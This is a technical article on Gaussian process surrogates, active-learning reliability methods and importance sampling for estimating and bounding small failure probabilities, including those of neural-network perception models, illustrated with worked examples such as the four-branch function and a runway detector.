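# Gaussian process surrogates for small failure probabilities, and whether they can bound the failure rate of a learned perception model

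## Why small failure rates are hard to measure with few tests

The failure probability of a system is the chance that it fails on an input drawn at random from the conditions it will meet in use. Structural engineers estimate it for loaded structures, and developers of aircraft and cars estimate it for software. When each test takes minutes or hours, engineers cannot run enough random tests to observe rare failures. They often fit a surrogate, a fast statistical model, to the few results they have and use it in place of the test. The Gaussian process is a popular surrogate. It is a probability distribution over functions that gives a prediction and an uncertainty at every untested input. Researchers have since fitted Gaussian processes to the test results of neural networks that read camera images. Observed failures are scarce there too, because someone has to render or film each test and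 label it, and a good network seldom fails. Showing that the resulting estimate is an upper limit on the failure rate is harder than showing that it is a good guess.

### What counts as a failure

Let x stand for one set of conditions: loads and material strengths for a beam, or distance, viewing angle and weather for a camera system. The operating distribution, with density π(x), describes how often each set of conditions occurs in use. A limit-state function g(x) has a sign that shows whether the system fails, and its size is the margin. Moustapha, Marelli and Sudret (2021), in *Active learning for structural reliability*, follow the usual convention that the system fails when g(x) ≤ 0. The failure probability is then

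p = P(g(X) ≤ 0) = ∫ 1[g(x) ≤ 0] π(x) dx,

where 1[·] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The integral adds up the operating probability of every failure region, meaning every connected set of inputs on which the system fails. A large failure region in weather that never occurs adds nothing to p, while a thin one in everyday conditions can account for nearly all of it. It also follows that p belongs to a system and an operating distribution together. A detector has one failure probability over a desert airfield and another over a foggy coast, and a figure for the first is no guide to the second unless somebody accounts for the distribution shift.

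*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) defines a failure as any violation of a stated specification. Its example, that a test vehicle "shall not collide with pedestrians", concerns the vehicle and its surroundings together. A perception model is only one part of the vehicle, so its testers need a narrower specification. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) tests a neural network that locates the runway in images from an aircraft's forward camera, and counts a failure when the network misses the runway.

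On the road, the obvious failure is a missed pedestrian, but the tester still has to decide how close the person must be, how well the predicted box must fit, and whether one bad frame is enough. These choices can change p by orders of magnitude. For example, a detector that loses a pedestrian in one frame and recovers in the next fails if each frame is scored separately, but passes if the encounter is scored as a whole. The specification also determines whether there is a usable margin. A confidence score minus its acceptance threshold shows how close a pass came to failing, whereas a hit-or-miss result gives only the sign of g.

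Searching for failures, which Corso and colleagues call falsification, is a separate task from estimating their rate. It ends when someone finds an input that makes the system fail. One such input proves that failures exist but does not establish their rate, since the conditions behind it may almost never occur.

### The price of random testing

The plainest way to estimate p is Monte Carlo sampling: draw N inputs independently from the operating distribution, run the system on each, and divide the number of failures by N. Every test fails with probability p, so the estimate has variance p(1 − p)/N. Dividing the standard deviation by p gives the relative error,

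√((1 − p)/(Np)) ≈ 1/√(Np) when p is small.

In N tests of a system that fails with probability p, the tester can expect Np failures. The precision of the estimate depends on the number of failures observed, and a 10% error requires about 100 of them, regardless of how many tests pass. *Sequential design of computer experiments for the estimation of a probability* (Bect, Ginsbourger and colleagues, 2010) calculates that this takes about 50,000 runs when p = 0.002, or 35 days at one minute a run. At one failure in a million, the same precision takes 100 million runs, or 190 years on the same computer.

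Still, the Monte Carlo estimate is right on average, and its error does not depend on the number of variables in x or the shape of the failure regions. Any method that needs far fewer tests must get the missing information from another source, usually an assumption about g.

Often a tester does not need p to within 10% and would settle for assurance that it lies below some level. The exact binomial bound, which Clopper and Pearson introduced in 1934, provides that. Suppose X of n independent tests fail. The upper bound p_U at confidence 1 − α solves

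Σ (from k = 0 to X) C(n, k) p_U^k (1 − p_U)^(n − k) = α,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tests out of n. In words, p_U is the failure probability at which a result as good as the observed one would have only probability α. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, notes that the exact method keeps its promised coverage for every possible true value of p, and that the price is a wider interval than approximate methods give. NIST, the US standards agency, works through a case with 4 defective items in a sample of 20. The observed rate is 20%, and the upper end of the 90% two-sided interval, which is also the 95% one-sided bound, is 40%.

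With no failures, the sum has only one term, (1 − p_U)^n = α, so p_U = 1 − α^(1/n). Since ln 0.05 ≈ −3, p_U is approximately 3/n at 95% confidence. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) give this rule for n above 30 and urge surgeons to remember it whenever a colleague reports a complication rate of zero. Even 300 operations without a complication are compatible with a complication rate of 1%. In a long series, one failure raises the numerator from 3.0 to about 4.7, and a second raises it to 6.3.

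| Failure probability p | Random tests for a 10% relative error | Failure-free tests needed for a 95% upper bound of p | Chance that 1,000 random tests show no failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 10,000 | 299 | 0.004% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 100,000 | 2,995 | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 million | 29,956 | 90% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 10 million | 299,572 | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 100 million | 2,995,731 | 99.9% |

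The last column shows that a clean record of 1,000 tests does little to distinguish between low failure rates. A system that fails once in 10,000 inputs produces such a record nine times out of ten, and a system that is a hundred times safer nearly always does. A post from the Stanford AI Lab on testing autonomous systems lists as an open question how confident we can be that a system is safe when tests find no failures. If n random tests find none, counting gives an upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate, at 95% confidence. A clean count alone cannot support a much lower bound at that confidence, because n random tests miss failure regions with a total operating probability just under 3/n slightly more than 5% of the time.

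Even this modest bound holds only if the tests are independent draws from the operating distribution and the system stays the same throughout. Thirty thousand video frames from 20 drives may provide little more information than 20 tests, since neighbouring frames show almost the same scene. Retraining the network produces a new system, so the test count restarts at zero.

### Testing where failures are likely

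Importance sampling lowers the cost by drawing tests from a different distribution, q(x), that is richer in failures, and then correcting for the change. The correction follows from multiplying and dividing by q inside the integral:

p = ∫ 1[g(x) ≤ 0] π(x) dx = ∫ 1[g(x) ≤ 0] (π(x)/q(x)) q(x) dx.

The second form is an average over q, so we can estimate p by drawing x₁, …, x_N from q and taking the mean of 1[g(xᵢ) ≤ 0] π(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ). This weights each failure by how likely it is in use relative to how likely it is in testing. The identity holds for any q that can produce every failure the operating distribution can produce.

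If a detector fails only in fog, on one foggy approach in five, and 1% of approaches are foggy, then p = 0.002, as in the case that Bect and colleagues work out. A tester who runs half the tests in fog sees, on average, one failure in every ten tests. Weighting each failure by 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 brings the average back to 0.002. This lowers the variance enough that a 10% error takes about 900 tests instead of 50,000.

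The saving depends on guessing correctly where the detector fails. Suppose the same detector also fails on one clear approach in 2,000, which nobody suspects, so that the true p is close to 0.0025. About 450 of the 900 tests fall in clear weather, and there is an 80% chance that none of them fails. The tester then reports roughly 0.002, which is a fifth too low, with an error bar of about 10%, and cannot detect the omission from the data. In most of the other cases, one clear-weather failure turns up with a weight of 1.98, a hundred times that of a failure in fog, and the estimate jumps to about 0.004. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its mean over many repetitions is correct, but a single series of tests will probably give a figure that is too low.

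Moss and colleagues point out that the ideal sampling distribution q is the operating distribution restricted to the failure regions. Every weight would then equal the failure probability p, so a single test would give p exactly. But constructing this q requires already knowing the failure regions and p. A surrogate is one way to approximate them from few tests.

### The Gaussian process

Counting treats each test as silent about every other input. If a detector finds the runway at 2 miles in clear air, the binomial bound makes no use of the fact that it will very likely find it at 2.1 miles too. A Gaussian process builds that expectation in. Before any test it treats the values of g at any finite set of inputs as jointly normal, with a mean (commonly zero) and with covariances that a kernel k(x, x′) supplies. The kernel sets how strongly the model expects results at two inputs to agree.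 One simple choice, which Moss and colleagues used for the runway detector, is

k(x, x′) = σ² exp(−|x − x′|/ℓ).

Here σ is the typical size of g, and ℓ is the length scale, the distance over which the correlation between values of g fades. The correlation is 0.37 for points one length scale apart and 0.05 for points three length scales apart. This kernel suits functions that vary abruptly, while other kernels assume smoother functions.

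Suppose the tester has run n tests and collected the results in a vector y. Let K be the n × n table of kernel values between the tested inputs, and k(x) the list of kernel values between a new input x and each tested one. Conditioning the normal distribution on the results gives a prediction m(x) and a variance s²(x):

m(x) = k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ y

s²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ k(x).

The prediction is a weighted sum of the observed results, with the most weight usually on tests near x. The variance is zero at a tested input if the test has no noise, and it approaches σ² far from all tested inputs. The second formula does not include the results y, so once the kernel is fixed, the uncertainty depends only on where the tests lie. A surprising result gives the same variance as an expected one at the same input, unless the tester refits σ and ℓ.

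A small example shows how much the length scale matters. A detector has passed two tests, at 1 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, each with a margin of +1, and the tester wants a prediction at 2 miles. With σ = 1 and ℓ = 1 mile, the kernel value is exp(−2) = 0.135 between the two tests and exp(−1) = 0.368 between either test and the midpoint. Each result gets the weight 0.368/(1 + 0.135) = 0.324, so the predicted margin is 0.648. The variance is 1 − 2 × 0.324 × 0.368 = 0.762, which gives a standard deviation of 0.873. Under a normal distribution with this mean and standard deviation, the probability of a margin below zero is 23%.

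If only the length scale changes, to ℓ = 3 miles, the predicted margin at the midpoint rises to 0.947, the standard deviation shrinks to 0.567, and the probability of failure there is 4.7%. With ℓ = 10 miles it is 0.08%, nearly 300 times lower than with the original length scale, although the tester has the same two passes in every case.

To estimate p, one computes the chance of failure at each input this way and averages it over the operating distribution. Evaluating the surrogate takes little compute, so one can run it on the 50,000 or 100 million draws that were infeasible on the real system. The compute needed for fitting grows with the cube of n, which is not a problem when tests are scarce.

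According to Bect and colleagues, the kernel in computer experiments is generally stationary, meaning that it depends only on the difference x − x′. Using a stationary kernel means assuming that g is equally smooth everywhere, including in clear air and at the edge of a fog bank. This assumption is often reasonable for a steel beam, whose stress changes gradually with load, but no physical law supports it for a neural network.

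Around 1960, researchers in geostatistics, time-series analysis and optimisation began to model unknown functions as Gaussian processes. Geostatisticians called the technique kriging, and by the late 1980s statisticians were applying it to expensive computer simulations. Since the 1970s, structural engineers had approximated the boundary g = 0 by a plane or a quadratic surface near the most probable failure point, but this works badly when g is strongly nonlinear or has several failure regions. They later fitted polynomials to simulation results. Moustapha and colleagues single out two methods, EGRA (2008) and AK-MCS (2011), that replace the polynomial with a Gaussian process and use it to choose each new simulation, which is called active sampling. By then, testers of collision-avoidance systems and automated cars were turning to importance sampling, which Corso and colleagues survey. Moss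 and colleagues then applied the surrogate to a learned image model. They had to adapt it because the earlier methods needed a real-valued margin and their runway detector returned only hit or miss. By 2026 the combination of surrogate and importance sampling had reached industry. The workflow in DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* first finds the likely failure region, then concentrates tests there and certifies a failure probability by importance sampling. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, announced for release in November 2026, also covers failure probability estimation.

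### Estimate, credible bound, confidence bound

An estimate is a best guess at p and may be too high or too low. A credible bound is an upper limit that p falls below with a stated probability, given the test results and assuming the prior model is right. A confidence bound comes from a procedure that, over many repetitions, gives a limit at or above p in a stated share of cases, whatever p is. All three are reported as a single small number, so people easily confuse them.

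Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, compute the observed rate, a confidence bound and credible bounds from the same data. Doctors gave a new contrast agent to 167 patients and saw no serious reactions. The observed rate is therefore zero, but nobody would accept that as the risk. The 95% confidence bound is 3/167, or 1.8%. A credible bound requires a prior distribution for p. A uniform prior gives 3/168, which is nearly the same. Winkler and colleagues then chose a prior based on what doctors knew about the old agent, with a mean of 0.15% and a 95% chance that the risk was below 0.75%. This gave a credible bound of 0.11%, sixteen times lower than the confidence bound.

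Most of that gap comes from the prior, which put the 95% limit at 0.75% before the trial began. That is already well below any limit that counting 167 clean cases could establish, and the data lowered it further. The tighter figure makes better use of what doctors know if the old agent is a good guide to the new one, but if it is a poor guide, the data from the 167 patients cannot reveal the mistake. Using a supposedly noninformative prior doesn't solve the problem. Winkler and colleagues tried a family of such priors and got bounds ranging from 1.8% down to almost zero.

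They argue that analysts should state the prior and report the whole distribution rather than rely on a cautious estimate, because an upper bound is not always the safe choice. They came to the problem when the newborn daughter of one of them tested positive in a screening programme that had previously given about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the upper bound of 3/13,000 as the false-positive rate gave her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder, while using their posterior mean of 1/14,000 gave 5.3%. The upper bound, meant to be conservative, had made the disorder look less likely. This problem seldom arises in a safety case for a detector, because a higher miss rate nearly always makes the vehicle look worse, but the safety case should still state the prior.

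Under the statistician Jerzy Neyman's definition, the 95% in a confidence bound describes the procedure before anyone has seen the data, so "95% confidence that p is below 1%" does not mean a 95% probability that p is below 1%. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the difference with a deliberately absurd rule for estimating a mean from two observations. If the first observation is larger, the interval is the whole number line, and otherwise it is empty. The interval contains the mean half the time, so the rule is a valid 50% procedure, yet anyone who sees the interval knows for certain whether it contains the mean. The binomial bound is far more sensible than this rule, but its confidence level also describes the procedure. The review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*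 reports that misunderstandings of confidence intervals are common in every population that researchers have studied, including experienced people.

A Gaussian process can produce both an estimate and a credible bound. The bound is found by drawing many functions at random from the fitted process, computing the failure probability of each, and taking the value that only 5% of them exceed. The prior here is the kernel, which describes how the system behaves at every untested input rather than just one unknown rate. In the runway example, the tester who chose a length scale of 10 miles almost ruled out a failure region between the two passing tests. A confidence bound has to allow for detectors that have a failure region there.

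## How active sampling estimates a small failure probability

The runway tester who has passes at 1 and 3 miles could run one more test to find out what happens at 2 miles. Active sampling uses a rule to choose each new test. The failure probability depends only on the sign of g, so a test near the boundary g = 0 can change the estimate a lot, while one deep inside the safe region, where the predicted margin is already large, barely changes it. After each result, the tester refits the Gaussian process, scores every candidate input and runs the next test at the input with the best score.

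### The AK-MCS loop

Echard, Gayton and Lemaire (2011), in *AK-MCS*, published the version that many later methods modify. The name is short for active learning with kriging and Monte Carlo simulation. Huang, El Hami and Radi (2016), in *Overview of Structural Reliability Analysis Methods*, set out its steps, which in outline are these:

1. Draw a large pool of inputs from the operating distribution, without testing any of them.
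2. Pick a few pool points at random as the initial design, and run the real test on each.
3. Fit the Gaussian process to all results so far.
4. Predict g at every pool point. The share of points with a prediction of zero or less is the current estimate of p.
5. Compute the score U at every pool point and find the lowest.
6. If the lowest U is below 2, run the real test at that point and go back to step 3.
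7. Otherwise stop testing and check the size of the pool. If plain Monte Carlo with that many points would have a relative error of 5% or more, add points to the pool and go back to step 4.

Only steps 2 and 6 use expensive runs. At p = 0.0045 the pool needs nearly 90,000 points for a 5% error.

The size of the initial design is mostly a matter of habit, and Bect and colleagues call the right size a largely open question. Some statisticians recommend ten runs per input variable. EGRA, the 2008 method of Bichon and colleagues, starts with (d + 1)(d + 2)/2 runs for d variables, which is six for two variables. It spreads them by Latin hypercube sampling, which cuts the range of each variable into equal slices and puts one point in each slice. The size matters because the first estimate of the length scale comes from these runs alone. Later runs cluster near the boundary, and Bect and colleagues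 warn that points placed that way are not guaranteed to give a good estimate of the kernel parameters.

The score in step 5 is

U(x) = |m(x)| / s(x),

the distance of the predicted margin from zero, measured in standard deviations. The surrogate classifies x by the sign of m(x). Under the fitted Gaussian process the true margin has a normal distribution around m(x), and the classification is wrong if the true margin lies on the other side of zero. For that it has to deviate from m(x) by more than U standard deviations in one particular direction. The probability is Φ(−U), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution: 50% at U = 0, 16% at U = 1 and 2.3% at U = 2. The familiar 5% for two standard deviations counts both tails, but only one of them changes the sign.

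At the midpoint of the runway example, a length scale of 1 mile gives U = 0.648/0.873 = 0.74, which is low enough for AK-MCS to keep testing. A length scale of 10 miles gives U = 3.2, and AK-MCS would leave the midpoint untested. The 2.3% figure is therefore reliable only if the kernel is well chosen.

### The four-branch function

Researchers have tried a great many variants of this loop on one small test problem, the four-branch series system. A series system fails as soon as one component fails, so its margin is the smallest of the component margins:

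g(x₁, x₂) = min { 3 + 0.1(x₁ − x₂)² − (x₁ + x₂)/√2,
3 + 0.1(x₁ − x₂)² + (x₁ + x₂)/√2,
(x₁ − x₂) + k/√2,
(x₂ − x₁) + k/√2 }.

The inputs are independent standard normal variables, and k is 6 or 7. The geometry is easier to see after a rotation by 45 degrees. With a = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and b = (x₁ − x₂)/√2, which are again independent standard normals, the system fails if

a ≥ 3 + 0.2b², or a ≤ −(3 + 0.2b²), or b ≤ −k/2, or b ≥ k/2.

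Two curved caps lie opposite each other along one diagonal, and two half-planes lie opposite each other along the other. At k = 6 all four begin exactly three standard deviations from the centre. They touch only at corners more than five standard deviations out, so they are effectively four separate failure regions. The half-planes have a combined probability of 0.00270, and the caps, by integration, add 0.00176. The total of 0.00446 matches the figure that *An active-learning algorithm that combines sparse polynomial chaos expansions and bootstrap* (2017) obtained from 100 million random samples. At k = 7 the half-planes begin 3.5 standard deviations out and p falls to about 0.0022, most of it from the caps.

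On the diagonal b = 0, the margin is 3 − |a|, which is simple enough to work out the first picks by hand. Suppose the initial design has runs at a = 0, with margin 3, and at a = ±4, with margin −1, and the kernel is the exponential one from the runway example with σ = 2 and ℓ = 4. At a = 2 the predicted margin is 0.89 with a standard deviation of 1.36, so U = 0.65 and the predicted sign has a 26% chance of being wrong. At a = 2.94 the predicted margin is zero, so U = 0. AK-MCS therefore runs the pool point nearest to a = 2.94 or to its mirror image at −2.94, which has the same score. The run at 2.94 returns a margin of 0.06, which moves the predicted boundary on that side to 3.00, the true value.

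On the whole plane, the surrogate has to find all four branches, and g has creases where it switches from one branch to another. *Reliability analysis of arbitrary systems based on active learning* (2023) avoids the creases by fitting a separate surrogate to each branch. In one illustrated run of the method, the surrogates had identified all four branches by the fourth iteration. The added evaluations all went to the curved branches, because the polynomial trend in the surrogate already fitted the straight ones. Fitting separate surrogates requires a test that reports all four margins. If the test reports only the smallest, a single surrogate has to fit the creases too.

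*Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design for structural reliability analysis* (2020) reprints results in which Echard and colleagues, using the single surrogate, needed 126 runs to get an estimate of 0.004416, 1% below the reference. A pool of a million points has a random error of 1.5% at this p, so the gap is within that error. Plain Monte Carlo would need about a million real runs for the same precision. The result was repeatable in *Variance based sensitivity analysis for Monte Carlo and importance sampling reliability assessment* (2020), where AK-MCS averaged 128 runs and an estimate of 0.00448 over 100 repetitions.

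A surrogate can estimate the total number of failures accurately while misclassifying individual points. *Gaussian process surrogates for failure detection* (2015) compared a final surrogate with the true function on 100,000 points, of which 234 were failures. The surrogate predicted 231 failures. It missed 11 of the true failures and classified 8 safe points as failures, so the errors nearly cancelled in the total.

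### Other scores for the next test

As the diagonal example shows, U is zero everywhere on the predicted boundary, however accurately the runs have located that part of it, so the choice among boundary points is close to arbitrary. Li, Geng and Chen (2023), in *CSP-free adaptive Kriging surrogate model method for reliability analysis*, note that the chosen points can cluster in a few areas and increase the number of runs needed.

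EGRA uses a different score, the expected feasibility function. It takes a band around zero whose half-width ε is 2s(x), and averages how far inside the band the margin falls:

EFF(x) = ∫ (from −ε to ε) (ε − |y|) f(y) dy,

where f is the normal density with mean m(x) and standard deviation s(x). Bect and colleagues show that this equals s(x) times a quantity that depends only on the chance of a wrong sign. Working it out gives 1.22 s(x) at U = 0 and 0.38 s(x) at U = 2. Among points on the predicted boundary, expected feasibility therefore favours the one with the largest uncertainty.

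The straddle score, which Bryan and colleagues introduced in 2005 for mapping threshold boundaries, does much the same with less algebra:

straddle(x) = 1.96 s(x) − |m(x)|.

It is positive exactly when the 95% interval for the margin contains zero. The next test goes where it is largest.

To see how the scores disagree, compare a candidate on a well-mapped stretch of boundary, with m = 0.01 and s = 0.05, and a candidate in unexplored territory, with m = 1.5 and s = 1:

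| Candidate | U | Chance of wrong sign | Expected feasibility | Straddle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the mapped boundary | 0.2 | 42% | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Unexplored | 1.5 | 6.7% | 0.64 | 0.46 |

U places the next run on the mapped boundary, where the result will probably change the estimate very little. Expected feasibility and the straddle score place it in the unexplored area. Neither choice is always right, because all three formulas score each point on its own, without accounting for how many other inputs the result would classify as safe or failing, or how often those inputs occur in use.

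Stepwise uncertainty reduction takes both into account. Bect and colleagues start from the error of the failure probability itself and ask which test would leave the smallest expected squared error. Planning all remaining tests at once is computationally out of reach, so they treat each test as if it were the last. Even then they found no closed formula, and they minimise an upper bound instead. One of their four bounds leads to

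J(x) = E[ ∫ τ(y) π(y) dy, given that the next test is at x ].

τ(y) is the chance of a wrong sign at y after the new result, and the integral averages it over the operating distribution. The result at x is unknown, so the computer tries 12 possible values, weighted by their probability under the Gaussian process. For each value, it updates the surrogate and recomputes τ across the pool, then it averages the results. Repeating this for every candidate is slow. Bect and colleagues reduced the computation by keeping only the few hundred pool points with the highest chance of a wrong sign, and lost almost no accuracy.

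They then compared the scores on the four-branch function with k = 6, using ten initial runs, a pool of 30,000 points and 100 repetitions. The table gives the average number of further runs after which the estimate stays within a given distance of the pool's failure rate.

| Score | Within 10% | Within 3% | Within 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise uncertainty reduction (best variant at the 10% level) | 16.1 | 25.7 | 36.0 |
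| Expected feasibility | 18.9 | 28.3 | 37.7 |
| U | 21.0 | 29.2 | 36.4 |

Stepwise uncertainty reduction saves about five runs when a rough answer is enough, but almost none when the answer must be precise. That saving is worthwhile if each run takes a day of computing. Otherwise, U is usually the better choice because it is simpler. The last column also makes all three scores look more accurate than they are. A pool of 30,000 points has a random error of about 9% at this p, so an estimate within 1% of the pool's value can still be far from the true value.

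Bect and colleagues also tested the scores on 4,000 random functions of one, two or three variables. The ranking was similar, and all the better-tuned scores beat a design that spreads the runs evenly. But the functions came from a Gaussian process with the same kernel that the scores used, so the kernel was certain to be right, which a tester with a real system can't assume.

### When to stop

In the comparison above, the experimenters knew the true failure probability and could see when the estimate had settled. A tester who doesn't know it has to decide from the surrogate alone whether the estimate has settled.

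AK-MCS stops once U is at least 2 at every pool point, which limits the chance of a wrong sign at each point to 2.3% but doesn't usefully limit the total number of wrong signs. If all points in a pool of a million sat exactly at U = 2, about 23,000 would be expected to have the wrong sign, five times the number of true failures at k = 6. In practice, the great majority of points are far above 2 by the time the last one reaches it, so the rule tends to waste runs. *REAK* (2020) estimates the largest error that the doubtful points could cause in the failure probability, and stops once this drops below 5%. On the four-branch function, it took 60 runs and had an actual error of 2.16%, while AK-MCS took 125 runs and had an error of 0.01%. Few testers would consider that gain in accuracy worth 65 more runs.

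Other rules target the same waste. *Variance based sensitivity analysis for Monte Carlo and importance sampling reliability assessment* separates the variance that comes from the surrogate from the variance that comes from the finite pool. Refining the surrogate helps little once the pool is the larger source of error. AK-MCS took 1.9 times as many runs as this method to reach the same accuracy. The method in *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design for structural reliability analysis* stops sampling when the uncertainty about p falls below a chosen level, and it reports an interval for p instead of a single number. The interval contained the Monte Carlo value at all three levels tested on the four-branch function.

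EGRA stops when the largest expected feasibility is below 0.001. Unlike U, expected feasibility has the units of the margin, so measuring the margin in kilonewtons instead of newtons makes the rule a thousand times looser.

Stopping after a small, fixed number of runs is risky because the estimate may not approach p steadily. *AK-MCS-C2* (2026) tracked four scores over 50 repetitions of the four-branch problem. For two of them, including expected feasibility, the estimate at k = 6 rose to about 0.0055, 23% too high, near the twelfth added run. Wide uncertainty in unexplored areas had enlarged the predicted failure region. The region shrank once runs reached those areas, and after 51 to 66 runs the estimates from all four scores were within about 2% of the reference at k = 6 and within 8.1% at k = 7.

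An overestimate of this kind wastes time, but stopping too early with a confident surrogate is more dangerous. Li and colleagues do not stop sampling until at least one run lies close to the boundary, which they judge by comparing the run's margin with the slope of the surrogate. This rule prevents stopping before any of the boundary has been found, but once one stretch has been found, it does not help find another failure region where U is high throughout. *Inner optimizers in active-learning Kriging reliability analysis* (2026) reports underestimates of the failure probability where failure modes remained unlearned.

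### When failures are too rare for the pool

Step 7 of the loop requires a pool of about 400/p points. At p = 0.0045 that is about 89,000 points, which a computer can handle easily. At one in a million it is 400 million points, and the computer has to predict g at each one after every run. At one in a billion it is 400 billion points, which would take 6.4 terabytes to store for two input variables.

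A smaller pool makes both the failure count and the search for the failure region less reliable. At p = 10⁻⁶, a pool of a million points has a 37% chance of containing no failures. Moustapha and colleagues point out that active sampling may then never converge, because no candidate lies inside the failure region. Even if a few points land there, candidates are sparse in the tails of the distribution, where the surrogate needs runs.

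Li and colleagues search for the lowest score with particle swarm optimisation instead of a pool. A set of trial points moves through the input space, each drawn towards the best position it has found and the best any of them has found. The search covers six standard deviations in each direction for each variable, with a penalty to discourage points too far out to matter. They use Monte Carlo only at the end, to count predicted failures on the finished surrogate. This still takes 400/p predictions, but only once instead of after every run.

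Importance sampling reduces the number of points needed. In 2013 Echard and colleagues replaced the pool in AK-MCS with points drawn around the most probable failure point, which is the point on the failure boundary where the operating density is highest. If the boundary is nearly flat, about half of these points fail, however small p is. But this can leave other failure regions almost unsampled. The four-branch function with k = 6 has four equally probable failure points, and a pool centred on one of them contains hardly any points in the other three regions.

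*Metamodel-based importance sampling for structural reliability analysis* (2011) lets the surrogate shape the sampling density instead. The ideal density requires knowing the failure regions, so the method approximates it by weighting each input by the failure probability that the Gaussian process assigns to it:

q(x) ∝ Φ(−m(x)/s(x)) π(x).

This density can have several peaks, and it keeps some weight on inputs where the surrogate's prediction is uncertain. The method was efficient on problems with up to 100 variables. *Extension of AK-MCS for the efficient computation of very small failure probabilities* also replaces the Monte Carlo pool, and targets systems with several failure regions and failure probabilities between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹.

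Subset simulation, which Au and Beck introduced in 2001, reaches rare failures in stages. Choose decreasing margin levels b₁ > b₂ > … > b_k = 0, and let F_i be the event that g(X) ≤ b_i. Each event contains the next, so the failure probability is a product of conditional probabilities:

p = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(F_k | F_{k−1}).

A small probability can be written as a product of factors that are not themselves small. For example, one in a million is the product of six factors of 0.1, and 1,000 samples are enough to estimate one such factor to within about 10% of its value.

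In practice the tester sets the levels from the samples. The tester draws 1,000 inputs from the operating distribution, computes their margins and places b₁ so that the 100 inputs with the lowest margins fall below it. Each of those 100 inputs then starts a Markov chain, a random walk that follows the operating distribution but rejects any step that would raise the margin above b₁. The tester runs the chains until there are again 1,000 inputs in F₁, uses the lowest 100 to set b₂, and repeats the process until the level reaches zero. For p = 10⁻⁶ this takes 5,500 evaluations of g. Plain Monte Carlo with 5,500 runs would have about a 0.5% chance of finding even one failure.

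The error accumulates over the factors. With six factors it is about 23%, and somewhat more in practice because neighbouring steps of a chain resemble each other. The method also needs a graded margin, because a test that returns only hit or miss provides no intermediate levels.

For an expensive test, 5,500 runs are still too many. Running the chains on the surrogate replaces these runs with fast predictions, so each level can use 100,000 samples. This reduces the sampling error to about 2% with 550,000 predictions in total, while a pool needs 400 million predictions to reach 5%. Moustapha and colleagues list this combination as AK-SS. Li and colleagues object that the surrogate must then be accurate at every intermediate level as well as at g = 0, which can require many real runs.

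Most of these schemes treat mapping the boundary and estimating p as separate tasks. Renganathan and Booth (2026), in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, argue that this is wasteful when the estimate relies on a separate set of real runs, because most runs that trained the surrogate lie outside the failure regions and contribute nothing to the estimate. Their method uses every run for both tasks and has no score to optimise. After each fit, it computes the failure probability at ten million points from the operating distribution and smooths the weighted points into a density close to the ideal one. It then draws the next five tests at random from a mixture of this density and the operating distribution, whose share starts at 30% and shrinks slowly. The final estimate combines the surrogate's failure rate with a correction from the reweighted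 real runs.

On a two-variable test function with four failure regions, the five initial runs missed three of the regions, but the method had found all four by the 45th run. With p = 0.00009, the estimate settled after about 200 runs. For a steel shaft under bending and torsion, with five variables and p = 4.7 × 10⁻⁶, fewer than 100 runs gave a close estimate. The reference value for the shaft came from 50 million Monte Carlo samples, of which about 235 were failures, so it too has a random error, of roughly 6.5%.

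Renganathan and Booth prove that their sampling density converges to the ideal one as the number of runs grows, but a few hundred runs are far from that limit. Of 500 runs, at most 30%, or 150, come from the operating distribution. If a region has probability 10⁻⁴ and the surrogate gives no reason to sample it, the chance that any of those 150 runs lands there is at most about 1.5%.

Their method also scales poorly with the number of input variables, as they acknowledge. *A new gradient-free active subspace estimation method* (Breaz, Munoz Zuniga and colleagues, 2026) addresses systems with many variables. A function of 100 variables often changes appreciably along only a few directions, each a combination of the variables. The new method fits a Gaussian process, computes the slopes of its prediction across the input space and finds the directions in which those slopes are steepest. It then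 rotates the coordinates to line up with these directions, refits and repeats. Each round uses the same runs, so the rotations require no extra tests. Breaz and colleagues apply the procedure while learning an importance-sampling density, and on their test and industrial problems it reduced the number of simulations needed for a precise estimate. Its weakness is that a poor first surrogate gives the wrong directions, which biases the later rounds.

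## What the mathematics guarantees

When active sampling stops, the tester has a fitted Gaussian process and an estimate of p, and can turn these into an upper bound on p in two ways. The tester can treat the limit-state function g as a random draw from the Gaussian process, which gives a credible bound. Alternatively, the tester can treat g as fixed but unknown and get a confidence bound, but only by supplying a numerical limit on how rough g is.

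### The failure probability as a random variable

Each function drawn from the Gaussian process has a failure probability, so under the prior the failure probability is a random variable, S. Each test result makes some functions more probable and others less, which changes the distribution of S.

The mean of S is the chance of failure at each input, averaged over the operating distribution as before. Let

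p_n(x) = Φ(−m(x)/s(x))

be the chance, after n tests, that the system fails at input x. The order of averaging over functions and over inputs makes no difference, so

E[S] = ∫ p_n(x) π(x) dx.

This posterior mean counts an input with a 40% chance of failure as 0.4 of a failure, whereas the AK-MCS estimate counts it as a pass. If the prior is right, no estimate has a smaller expected squared error than the posterior mean.

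The rest of the distribution is harder to obtain because it depends on which inputs fail together. Suppose one kind of fog occurs on 2 in 10,000 approaches, and the surrogate assigns a 5% chance of failure to each of these approaches and zero to all others. The posterior mean of S is then 1 in 100,000. If the length scale is so short that the foggy approaches are nearly independent, about 5% of them fail, and S is close to its mean. If they either all pass or all fail, S is zero with probability 95% and 2 in 10,000 with probability 5%. The values of p_n(x) are the same in both cases.

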